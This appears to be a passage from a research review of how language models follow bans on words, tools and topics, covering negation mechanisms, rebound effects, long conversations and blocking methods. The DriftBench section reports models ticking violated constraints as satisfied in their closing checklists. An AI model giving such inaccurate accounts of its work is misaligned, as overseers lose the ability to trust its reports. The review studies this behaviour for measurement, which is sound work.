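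Most of the gap came from two instructions about the appearance of web pages. Models tend to write styling directly into each element of a page. One task required CSS Modules, which keeps the styling in a separate file, and models failed to use it in 17 of 21 runs. Another banned styling inside the elements, and models broke the ban in 19 of 21 runs. These 36 failures are more than three quarters of the 47 in the experiment. About 98% of the time, models followed the other instructions that went against their habits.

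The task that required CSS Modules was also unfair, because it asked for all the code in a single file and CSS Modules need a separate one. Tang attributed five failures to this conflict, but it may have contributed to others.

A smaller experiment tested whether one strong model, Anthropic's Opus, would obey eight bans on common Python tools and features, with nine runs per ban. The model broke the ban on urllib, a standard package for working with web addresses, in all nine runs. The results by task show no violations of the other seven bans in 63 runs.

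The urllib failures resemble the problem of aliases. The model opened connections with a lower-level tool, as instructed, but then split up a web address with urllib.parse, which is part of the banned package. A developer who only wanted to keep the model from fetching pages with urllib might not mind, but one who wanted no trace of the package would. Tang points out that the breadth of the ban may explain these failures as well as habit does.

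The length of the wording made little difference. Tang wrote the instructions as terse tags, short phrases and full sentences, and models followed those that went against their habits between 89.5% and 91.5% of the time. Tags such as "NO_TW", which bans the popular styling tool Tailwind, worked as well as full sentences. All three forms identified the banned tool, so the experiment doesn't test the advice to leave the name out. But seven bans that named a tool never failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that naming is the main danger.

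Tang did not measure how often models would have used each tool without the ban, so nobody can place these results on Rana's curve. A model might never have used some of the seven tools on those tasks anyway. Tang chose the instructions by judging what a model would normally do, and the wide range of results, from no failures to nine out of nine, shows that such judgements are unreliable.

The checking program also made many mistakes. It first reported 73 failures in the main experiment. Tang removed six by fixing one scoring rule, and a review of the remaining 67 found 20 false positives. Some came from keywords in comments, which don't affect how a program runs, and others from variables that shared a name with a banned module. Models that reviewed the code were more lenient than the program. They passed code that the program had failed in 29 cases and failed code that it had passed in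 11. The program's overall score in this comparison, 95.0%, fits the original 73 failures better than the corrected 47, so some of the 29 may have been the program's mistakes.

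## How models compute "not"

A ban could fail because the model overlooks the "not" and reads "Do not use the word 'Paris'" as a request for Paris. Recent models do overlook "not" in questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues reported in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) that eight models kept their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases after a program added a "not" to the question. For example, they answered "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

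### Questions with a "not" in them

Yoon and colleagues built 105,048 pairs of prompts, each with a question and its negated version. The questions come from six existing benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images. A program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to filter out the 17% of pairs with faulty grammar or an unclear or altered meaning.

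The repetition rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the "not", so not knowing the capital of Spain doesn't count against a model.

| Model | Repeated the original answer | New answers of the right kind | Original questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 94.3% | 32.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% | 44.8% |
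| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 96.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 87.2% | 39.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 93.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% | 54.3% |

When a model changed its answer, it nearly always gave another of the right kind, such as a different city. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

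GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers were the same, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 100 of 102 cases. A bigger concern is the odd questions, which the instructions for checking the pairs allowed even if they sounded unnatural. Hardly anyone asks "What is never the capital of India?", so a model might reasonably treat "never" as a mistake and answer the question without it. Some repetitions may therefore be guesses about what the user meant.

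### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

The researchers then used activation patching on four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, with questions where the model had successfully changed its answer. Each layer's attention is divided among several heads, which work in parallel. In layers 8 to 11, heads carry information about "not" to the words "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, other heads carry it from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The direct route from "not" to the end of the prompt had almost no effect.

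"Not" shifts the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting the average shift at layer 24 restored the original answer in 41.8% of cases, up from 4.6% without the subtraction. This worked far less well in two other models, raising the share from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B and leaving it at about 20% in Llama 3.1 8B, although layer 24 was not the most effective layer for either.

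According to Yoon and colleagues, three changes follow from this shift:

- Heads that normally retrieve the answer from the word "Spain" pay less attention to it. In one head, the share of attention on such words falls from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which helps to ensure that the new answer is still a city.
- Certain neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, promote a favourite alternative, such as "Paris".

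To test this account, the researchers reset selected parts of the model to the values they have when the question contains no "not". Resetting five heads brought back the original answer in 37.4% of cases, resetting 256 neurons did so in 43.6%, and resetting both did so in 56.3%. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen parts had little effect on the model's preference between the two answers.

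The evidence that the neurons promote an alternative is less clear. Doubling the effect of "not" on the 256 neurons made the original answer about 3,900 times less likely on average, but it also made the alternative about three times less likely. The neurons seem mainly to suppress "Madrid", which leaves "Paris" ahead.

The model's favourite answer also stays much the same whichever answer it has to avoid. A preference for "Paris" helps with the question about Spain but hurts with "What is not the capital of France?" Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when its favourite differed from the original answer and in 34.2% when they matched.

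The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. For example, the attention of the head in the first bullet falls only to 17.2%. Strengthening the changes in the heads and neurons together corrected only 42% of Gemma 3 12B's repetitions. Yoon and colleagues also found no sign that the selected heads retrieve the original answer more strongly in failures. This leaves unexplained why confident answers are harder to change.

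### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues propose a training method that exaggerates the effect of "not", and does so more when the model was more confident. For each possible first token of the answer, it computes a target logit:

target = original + β × (negated − original)

"Original" is the token's logit without "not", and "negated" is its logit with "not". The method uses the smallest β, from 1 to a limit of 20, at which some other token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead.

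Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" has 6, and "not" changes them to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still has the higher logit. Multiplying these changes by β = 2.67 gives targets of 4.67 for "Madrid" and 8.67 for "Paris", so "Paris" now leads by the 4 points that "Madrid" originally led by. If "Madrid" had started at 14 and "not" had changed both logits by the same amounts, β would have to be 5.33 to reverse the 8-point lead.

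After Gemma 3 12B was trained on one of the six benchmarks, repetition on that benchmark's test questions fell from 41.9% to 3.5%. The table compares the method with three others on the remaining five benchmarks. Diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

| Training | Repeated the original answer | New answers of the right kind | Diversity | Average on general tests |
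|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.04% |
| New method | 15.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.68% |
| Imitating sample alternatives | 13.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 76.98% |
| Penalising the original answer | 10.6% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 77.95% |
| DPO | 0.8% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.36% |

DPO, the method from the Pink Elephant study, almost eliminated repetition, but nearly half of the new answers were the wrong kind. The new method lowered the score on the general tests by 0.36 points and somewhat reduced diversity.

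### Two ways to represent "not a gas"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The paper, presented at ICML by a different group from the one behind IFEval, compared two hypotheses.

Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of the whole phrase "not an amphibian", and this representation promotes suitable answers, such as mammals.

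In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention in the early layers moves information about "not" to the word it negates. In Llama, attention around layer 14 of 32 then carries information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. Disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy.

The researchers used the logit lens to list the ten words this attention promotes most in each of several middle layers. The lists included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A language model labelled the lists and found words related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples. It found the negated concept itself among the most suppressed words in just over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

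The evidence that both occur is stronger than the evidence for which one dominates. The labelling model had many lists to search, and plenty of words fit a broad phrase such as "not in Asia", so some matches may be due to chance. The study doesn't report how often the same search finds such words when the prompt has no "not". A base rate of this kind overturned the attention evidence in *Semantic Gravity Wells*.

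### Shortcut heads

The same study shows how a model can register a negation and still give the wrong answer. It tested six base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) on 648 prompts. Each test compared the logits of two answers, such as "frog" and "dog", so guessing would score 50%. The correct answer had the higher logit in 92% to 97% of cases when the prompt did not contain "not", but in only 45% to 58% when it did.

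Yet "not" moved the logits in the right direction at least 95% of the time. If "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points without "not" and by 1 point with it, "not" has narrowed the gap, but "frog" still has the higher logit. This measure, which Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity, is lenient because even a tiny movement counts.

The researchers suspected that some heads in later layers promote "frog" simply because it goes with "amphibian". To test this, they restricted attention at the end of the prompt to the first and last tokens, which blocked information from the words between them. These two tokens already receive 64% to 80% of the attention there, so the change should disturb the model less than switching the heads off.

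Restricting attention from layer 17 onwards in Llama raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, and restricting it from layer 18 in Mistral raised accuracy from 45.2% to 65.9%. The other four models also improved. The late heads therefore cause some of the errors, but about a third of the answers were still wrong even with the best starting layer for each model.

Checkpoints from OLMo 2's training suggest that the shortcut forms early. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply and then partly recovered, which looks more like a learned bias towards "frog" than random guessing.

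### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies find that information about "not" reaches the words it modifies before it reaches the place where the answer forms, and that models suppress one answer and promote another. GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, also handles negation in its middle layers. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traces it mainly to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12 layers.

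Zhou and colleagues say the answer a model promotes depends on the negated phrase, so "not a gas" leads to "solid", but Yoon and colleagues say the model tends to promote the same favoured answers whichever answer it must exclude. The prompts may explain the difference, because "not a gas" has natural opposites that a model can learn, while "not the capital of Spain" covers every other city.

They also explain failures differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to separate heads that work against the negation, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak or favours the wrong answer. Both explanations could be true of the same model, since either strong opposition or weak correction would leave "Madrid" as the top answer. Neither study measured both on the same prompts.

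### Why a ban is different

Negating a question changes which fact it requests, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Adding "Do not use the word 'Madrid'" to "What is the capital of Spain?" still requests the same fact, but in other words. Ramnauth and Scassellati also distinguish negation, which changes what makes a statement true, from instructions of this kind, which are meant to keep a concept out of the text.

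| Reply | Negated question | Original question with "Madrid" banned |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Correct | Obeys the ban but is false |
| "Madrid" | Wrong | True but breaks the ban |
| "Any city except Madrid" | Correct | Breaks the ban |
| "The city with the Prado museum" | Wrong | Correct |

No reply in the table is right for both. The mechanism Yoon and colleagues describe would also be a poor way to obey the ban. A model that retrieves "Madrid" less strongly may describe the city less well, and one that promotes "Paris" will give a false answer.

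The ban also contains the word "Madrid", while the negated question does not. Listing items without repeating any is a closer parallel to the ban. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) found that a model listing a country's cities first promotes all of them, then uses attention to suppress those it has already named. Models can therefore suppress a name because it appears in the context, even when there is no "not".

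A ban may be harder to follow because it has to mention the word it forbids. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed how an instruction changes a model's internal state, then added that change to runs without the instruction. Adding the change from a "do not include" instruction often raised the forbidden word's score. Subtracting the change from an instruction to include the word worked better. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) also report attention heads in the middle layers that amplify forbidden words.

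A model can obey a ban even when its internal state contains a trace of the banned word. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B. At the end of the prompt, their average score in layer 3 was 0.67 when the model obeyed a ban on the concept and 0.39 when the prompt didn't mention it. The difference shrank in deeper layers. The classifiers can't show whether the model uses this trace to avoid the concept.

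Several results suggest that misreading "not" is at most part of the reason bans fail. Gemma 3 4B, which repeated its answer to 61% of negated questions, broke far fewer bans in *Don't Say It!* once its prompt listed the forbidden words. *Semantic Gravity Wells* rejects a "generic comprehension deficit" as the explanation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's failures. In 40% of those failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, so the model had registered the instruction to some extent. Misreading could explain some of the other failures, in which the probability hardly fell or even rose.

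Yoon and colleagues' training removed most of Gemma 3 12B's errors on negated questions but raised its strict IFEval score only from 80.22% to 80.41%, or one more prompt out of 541. The gain would probably have been larger if misreading "not" were a major reason models break bans. However, few IFEval prompts ban words, the model may already have obeyed most of those bans, and losses on other instructions could have hidden a gain on bans.

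Negative wording isn't always harder to follow. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on instructions to give answers of an exact length. The models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly eight words" and its equivalents for other lengths, 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", and 50.1% with "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words". In a test of nine models, moving the number to the end of a longer positive sentence reduced compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, almost as much as an "avoid" wording did. The study only covers counting, so it doesn't show which wording works best for banning a name.

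Neither negation study tested an instruction not to use a name. Yoon and colleagues show that recent models can fail to exclude a name they know, but their prompts don't ask the model to keep that name out of its text. Zhou and colleagues studied base models, which have no training in following instructions, and show that a model can process a negation correctly and then override the result.

A direct test would present the same facts to one model both as negated questions and as bans, then ask it whether sample replies break each ban. If the model correctly said that replying "Madrid" would break a ban but wrote it anyway, it would be unlikely that it had misread the ban.

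## Whether a ban holds over long text and many turns

Most of the tests described so far placed the ban close to the answer. In a deployed chatbot, thousands of tokens of conversation may come between a ban in the system prompt and the reply. The ban could fail because it is far back in the text, or because the user's later requests conflict with it.

### A ban followed by filler text

*Don't Think of the White Bear* introduced ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts that name a topic, ban a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt asks for a text about farm animals, bans "sheep" and adds a sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers measured how likely the banned word was to be the model's next token, but did not have the model write an answer. Every banned word is a single-token common noun, so the results may not carry over to titles and full names.

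The idea of ironic rebound, that trying to suppress a thought can make it come up more often, comes from psychology experiments on people. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes without thinking of a white bear. The students still thought of one more than once a minute. When then told to think of the bear, they did so about 22 times in five minutes, compared with 16 times for students who were told to think of it from the start.

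ReboundBench uses three kinds of filler: text about the same topic, grammatical text with little content, and restatements of the surrounding text. None of them contains the banned word. ReboundBench measures rebound in bits, and each extra bit makes the word twice as likely. The table shows each model's average rebound over all filler lengths, with negative values counted as zero.

| Model | Related text | Text with little content | Repetition |
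|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The researchers conclude that related text causes the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. The averages across models fit this order, at 2.7 bits for related text, 2.2 for text with little content and 1.5 for repetition. However, related text produced the most rebound in only five of the nine models, and in Bloom-560M repetition produced slightly more than related text.

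GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, showed almost no rebound. The researchers suggest that its training on more synthetic data may explain this, but they did not test it.

### What the measure counts as rebound

A positive score does not mean that the ban made the word more likely than it would have been without a ban. The score compares the word's probability after a given filler with its probability after the longest ones:

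rebound = log₂ P(word after this filler) − average log₂ P(word after the longest 5% of fillers)

The researchers chose this baseline because they expected the ban to have the least influence after the longest fillers, leaving the model's natural preference. But models also tend to repeat words from recent text, and that effect fades over long fillers too, so a harmless sentence such as "Many farms keep sheep" could produce the same pattern.

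Suppose the probability of "sheep" is 1 in 1,000 just after the ban and 1 in 8,000 after the longest filler. The rebound is 3 bits. If mentioning the topic without any instruction would have made the probability 1 in 500 just afterward, the ban halved it, but the measure still shows rebound.

Wegner and colleagues avoided this problem because all their students heard about the bear. The comparison group received the same two instructions in the opposite order.

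ReboundBench has a neutral condition, which omits the instruction not to mention the word. That instruction appears to be the only part of the prompt that names the word, so comparing prompts with and without it would measure the combined effect of naming the word and forbidding it. The paper defines a score for this comparison but reports no results for it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati came closer to separating the two effects by comparing bans on a concept with requests to include it. Their classifiers detected a weaker trace of the concept inside the model when the prompt banned it than when it asked for it. If bans backfired in the strong sense, the trace would have been stronger under the ban. But a request is not a neutral mention, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of "do not" either. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, most failures happened without a rise in the banned word's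 probability.

Five of the nine models in ReboundBench (GPT-2 Small, Pythia, Bloom, OPT and GPT-NeoX) were not trained to follow instructions. Such models process "do not mention sheep" mainly as text about sheep. The lack of instruction training can't explain all the results, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had that training, also showed rebound by this measure.

The 2025 abstract also says that rebound grows with longer fillers, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. In the eight models with clear rebound, it fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the fillers, and by definition it averages zero after the longest ones. The abstract of a later version of *Don't Think of the White Bear* omits this claim but keeps the other main ones.

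A few attention heads in the middle layers appear to drive the rebound in a banned word's probability. The researchers switched off individual heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has more than 1,000, and found that 15 to 20 typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. This is good evidence that these heads raise the banned word's probability in this model. But they may do the same for any word that appeared recently, and the researchers report no test on prompts that mention the word without banning it. The experiment also covered only one of the nine models.

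### A banned word in a 25-turn conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests the effect of distance more directly. In a scripted conversation about a faulty website, the model read a file with eight style rules at the second turn. Somewhere between the 5th and 25th turns, the user asked for a long report on the fault, and a program checked whether the report followed the rules. Gamage ran 30 conversations of each length and published results for each rule in four models.

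One rule banned the word "however". The models obeyed it in 90% to 100% of reports at every length, with no steady decline. This remained true when Gamage added descriptions of 20 software tools, about 10,000 tokens of extra text.

A ban on bullet points did much worse. Without the extra text, Mistral Large 3 obeyed it in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 20% at turn 25. Qwen 3.5 fell from 60% to 10%, while Gemma 4 31B never broke the ban.

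The paper's title attributes the difference to the type of rule, with bans fading and requirements lasting, but the detailed results don't fit this well. The bans on "however", headings and the first person mostly held, while Qwen was required to end every response with a fixed tag and did so less than half the time. A better explanation may be that models habitually use bullet points in long reports, just as they habitually answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. This is a guess, because Gamage didn't measure how often the models would have used bullet points or "however" without the rules.

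A violation can also make later ones more likely. Gamage notes that a bullet point in one reply stays in the conversation, where the model may imitate it. Similarly, if a chatbot calls Orwell's novel "1984" despite a ban on that name, it could copy the name in later replies.

### Pressure to improve a plan

In a conversation, pressure from the user is a risk as well as distance. A user who asks for a description of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* without its title, and then keeps asking the model to be more specific, pushes it towards the title. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Kruthof (2026) tested similar pressure on research plans in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*.

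Kruthof's benchmark, DriftBench, bans moves in a research plan rather than names. It contains 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. For example, a brief on measles outbreaks excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents and bans adding a computer simulation of how the disease spreads.

Seven models wrote plans under four conditions, for a total of 2,116 runs:

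- In the single-answer condition, the model wrote one plan.
- In the neutral condition, the user mostly just said "Continue." over six turns.
- In the pressure condition, the user asked for improvements over six turns, such as a more novel plan or an extra component.
- In the reminder condition, the user applied the same pressure, but the model also had to reflect on the brief after turns 2 and 4.

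A judge model scored how well the final plan followed the hard constraints, from 0 to 4. A plan scores 4 if it fully respects every constraint, 3 if it stretches one without clearly breaking any, 2 if it clearly breaks one, and lower if there are more violations. The score does not cover the banned moves.

Average adherence fell from 3.77 for single answers to 3.45 under pressure with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. Extra turns alone did little harm. In scores mostly from Opus, 33.2% of single answers scored below 4, compared with 31.3% of plans in the neutral condition and 53.2% under pressure.

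Most of the decline in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's plans came with the first request for improvement. Opus scored 42.1% of them below 4 after turn 1, 78.9% after turn 2 and 86.8% after turn 5. For GPT-5.4, the share of plans scored below 4 never exceeded 21.1%.

The hard constraints include 25 prohibitions, which are the most similar of the scored constraints to a ban on a name. Models followed these best. Under pressure, five commercial models stretched or broke prohibitions in 3.6% of checks, compared with 25.7% for limits on resources such as money. These figures are only a rough guide, because a language model sorted the constraints into types and nobody checked its labels.

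### Restating a rule and breaking it

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to reproduce the brief's objective, constraints and banned moves. The brief was still in the conversation, so this tested whether the model could find and copy the rules rather than remember them. The models nearly always could. In all 1,423 final tests that a length limit did not cut short, they reproduced at least 80% of the constraints and banned moves.

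The table shows how often a model passed this test but then wrote a final plan that scored below 4. The last column comes from the reminder condition, where GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus judged the other models.

| Model | Pressure, judged by Opus 4.6 | Pressure, judged by GPT-5.4 | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 8.0% |
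| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 92.1% |

Most models departed from a constraint in more than half of their pressure runs, even though they had just restated the rules correctly. Four of the seven did so by Opus's scoring, and six by GPT-5.4's. Opus gave 91.1% of the plans that departed from a constraint a score of 3, which means that they stretched a constraint without clearly breaking one.

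One run shows that a model can restate a rule correctly and still misapply it. In its first plan for the measles brief, before any pressure, Flash-Lite excluded counties with fewer than 1,000 residents instead of 10,000. The mistake remained in the final plan, where the model marked the rule as satisfied in its own checklist. Yet when Kruthof asked for the constraints after turn 5, the model correctly wrote 10,000.

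Asking a model to restate its ban shows whether it can still access the ban, but doesn't predict whether it will obey, since the models passed this test in runs that failed as well as runs that didn't. The models' checklists were also unreliable. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a commercial model stretched or broke a constraint. The models' final checklists covered 229 of these constraints, marked 223 as satisfied and flagged none.

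*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) reports the same pattern without repeated pressure to improve an answer. Zhu and Yuan gave seven recent models one lasting rule, such as always answering in exactly three bullet points, and checked whether they still followed it after 3 to 12 turns. The models broke the rule in 79 of 875 tests, but could still restate it in 70 of those 79 (88.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures. The other six models could restate the rule in 27 of their 32 failures (84.4%).

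An answer also counted as a failure if it followed the rule but did not do what the user asked, so some of the 70 failures may not be violations. The average success rate fell only slightly, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. The rules covered matters such as format, numbers and persona, not forbidden names.

These studies make forgetting an unlikely explanation for most of the failures, but they don't establish the cause. Kruthof suggests that models may prioritize the latest request, try to please the user or try to make the plan impressive.

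### What reminders achieved

In DriftBench, reminding models of the rules helped some much more than others. The failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. The remaining failures suggest that models did not break rules only because they had lost track of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate fell from 98.7% under pressure to 86.8% with reminders, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. A length limit had cut off many of its plans. Among plans with a complete final turn, the improvement was larger, as all 26 failed under pressure, compared with 11 of 20 with reminders.

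More specific warnings did not work reliably either. Kruthof had GPT-5.4-mini check the plan after each of the first five turns and flag any constraint the plan clearly violated. Of the four models tested this way, only Flash-Lite clearly improved. Its failure rate fell from 76.3% to 50.0%.

Zhu and Yuan also tried repeating the rule after a failure, which fully corrected 25 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47 failures and 24 of the other 32. Automatic reminders cause a problem, however, when a user changes the rule. In a small test with seven models and five scenarios, a system that kept enforcing the old rule made the models follow it in 74.3% of cases. Updating the stored rule reduced this to zero. A publisher that lifts a ban on a title once a quiz is over would therefore have to remove the reminder too.

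### When judges disagree

Of the two judges in DriftBench, GPT-5.4 scored much more strictly than Opus. On the same 1,057 runs, its adherence scores averaged 0.535 points lower on the scale from 0 to 4. Most plans written under pressure scored 3 or 4, so a small difference in strictness could turn a success into a failure. GPT-5.4 failed in 7.9% of pressure runs by Opus's scores and in 42.1% by its own.

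The judges agreed more closely on the effect of pressure. Their estimates of how far each model's adherence fell differed by at most 0.18 points. A consistently strict judge gives lower scores both with and without pressure, so much of its strictness cancels out when researchers compare the two scores.

This cancellation fails if different judges score the models being compared. An earlier version of Kruthof's paper used GPT-5.4 to judge Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus to judge the other models, so that no model judged its own work. It concluded that Sonnet was the worst of the seven. The revised version withdrew this claim because Llama-3.3-70B has the highest failure rate when Opus judges every model.

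Human raters found more violations than the judge did. Four people, including Kruthof, rated final plans without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Each plan received three ratings. The combined ratings showed at least one clear violation in 30 of 109 plans, but the judge scored only 5 of those 30 low enough to indicate one. It wrongly indicated a violation in only 2 of the other 79.

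The judge may have missed violations because it read the model's closing checklist, which usually marked the constraints as met, while the raters saw the plan without the checklist. The raters also disagreed with one another. On the same 55 plans, one found 31 violations and another found 86.

In Zhu and Yuan's study, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 93.3% of 120 answers. On the rest it was stricter, marking answers as failures when most of the raters had passed them. Zhu and Yuan had instructed it to count ambiguous cases as failures. The violation rate measured in a test of a topic ban could therefore depend on how the judge is instructed to treat hints.

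## Describing a word without saying it: the game of Taboo

A description of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that leaves out the title is useful only if a reader can still tell which book it is about. Similarly, players in the game of *Taboo* must guess a target word from a description that uses none of the forbidden words on its card. *Don't Say It!* used 194 Italian cards to compare three ways of enforcing such a ban, measuring how often models obeyed and whether anyone could guess the target from the descriptions.

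### The cards and the check

The study tested two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS normally reasons in writing before it answers, so the researchers ran it both with and without this step. Every prompt set a limit of 30 words for the description.

The prompt with the ban listed the forbidden words and also ruled out any word that shared a root with them. It did not forbid the target word, although the researchers counted using it in a description as an error. The Taboo prompt in *Playpen* (2025), an earlier set of games for language models, explicitly rules out the target, its parts and its variants.

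The checker compares stems and lemmas to find words with the same root. A stem is what remains after a program strips off a word's ending by rule, and a lemma is the word's dictionary form. In Italian, "casa" ("house") and "case" ("houses") share the stem "cas". "Vado" ("I go") and "andare" ("to go") don't share a stem, but both have the lemma "andare". Comparing stems also causes false positives, because "caso" ("chance") has the stem "cas" too.

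An exact string match would miss many violations in a language with many word endings. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, trained an English-to-Czech translation model to avoid words listed with each sentence. Only 9% of the banned words appeared in the translations in their exact form, but 34% appeared in some form. They then trained a model on stems, hoping it would avoid every form, but it still used 39% of the banned words and its translations were worse. One translation also kept the banned name "Assam", because avoiding it would have required knowing how Czech transcribes the name.

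### Three ways to enforce the ban

The simplest method is the prompt described above. The other two don't depend on the model following an instruction.

Constrained decoding blocks words while the model is writing. In one version, the software works out the stems and lemmas of the forbidden words in advance. It then blocks every token that begins with one of them or could form the beginning of one. The other version uses backtracking:

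1. The model writes freely until it completes a word.
2. The software compares the word's stem with those of the forbidden words.
3. If it finds a match, it returns to the first token of the word.
4. It blocks that token at that position only, and the model continues from there.

Steering changes the model's internal state. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the state down into about 65,000 features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. For each forbidden word, the software gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is …" and picked the feature that responded most strongly to the word. While Gemma wrote its description, the software adjusted the state h in layer 29 of 34:

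h′ = h + α·‖h‖·d

Here d is the average direction of the selected features, ‖h‖ is the size of the state, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the state away from the forbidden concepts. The prompt for this method did not mention the forbidden words.

Averaging the features probably weakens the method. If a card has five forbidden words and their features point in unrelated directions, only a fifth of the push acts against each word.

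### Why blocking removes harmless words

One card has the target "accipicchia", an Italian exclamation of surprise, and forbids the similar phrase "per la miseria". The software treated each word of the phrase as forbidden, including "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"). When it blocked stems in advance, it blocked 2,171 tokens for this card, including "larghezza" ("width"), which begins with "la". It blocked an average of 469 of the model's 262,145 tokens per card.

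A narrower block can miss the name, because a model can build the same name from several sequences of tokens. GPT-4 normally splits "1984" into "198" and "4", but it could also write "19" and then "84". Software that blocks only "4" after "198" would miss this. Capitalizing a name, or putting a space or punctuation mark before it, can also change the split. In one of Jon and colleagues' translations, a quotation mark before a banned Czech word led the model to build the word from different tokens, so the block missed it.

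*CHERRY* (2026) reports a similar leak in Korean. When the software blocked tokens made of whole Korean characters, the number of Korean characters in a model's answer to a Korean prompt fell from 46 to 9. The model built those nine from tokens that each stand for part of a character.

Backtracking is less vulnerable to both problems because it checks finished words. If the model rebuilds a forbidden word from other tokens, the software catches it again. It still loses some harmless words, because blocking a token at one position also blocks every other word that starts with that token there.

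In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) applied backtracking to whole English phrases to remove words that models overuse. One was the name "Elara", which Gemma 3 12B used in its stories about 85,000 times as often as people do in their writing.

Blocking tokens with a list of 8,000 words and phrases reduced Gemma's score for writing quality from 68 to 28 out of 100. Backtracking removed every listed item without lowering the score, but it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 items on the list and by 96% with 8,000. A ban on a single title should slow generation much less, because the model would seldom have to backtrack.

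The same software can also discourage a phrase without forbidding it. When the phrase appears, the software goes back and reduces the probability of its first token:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

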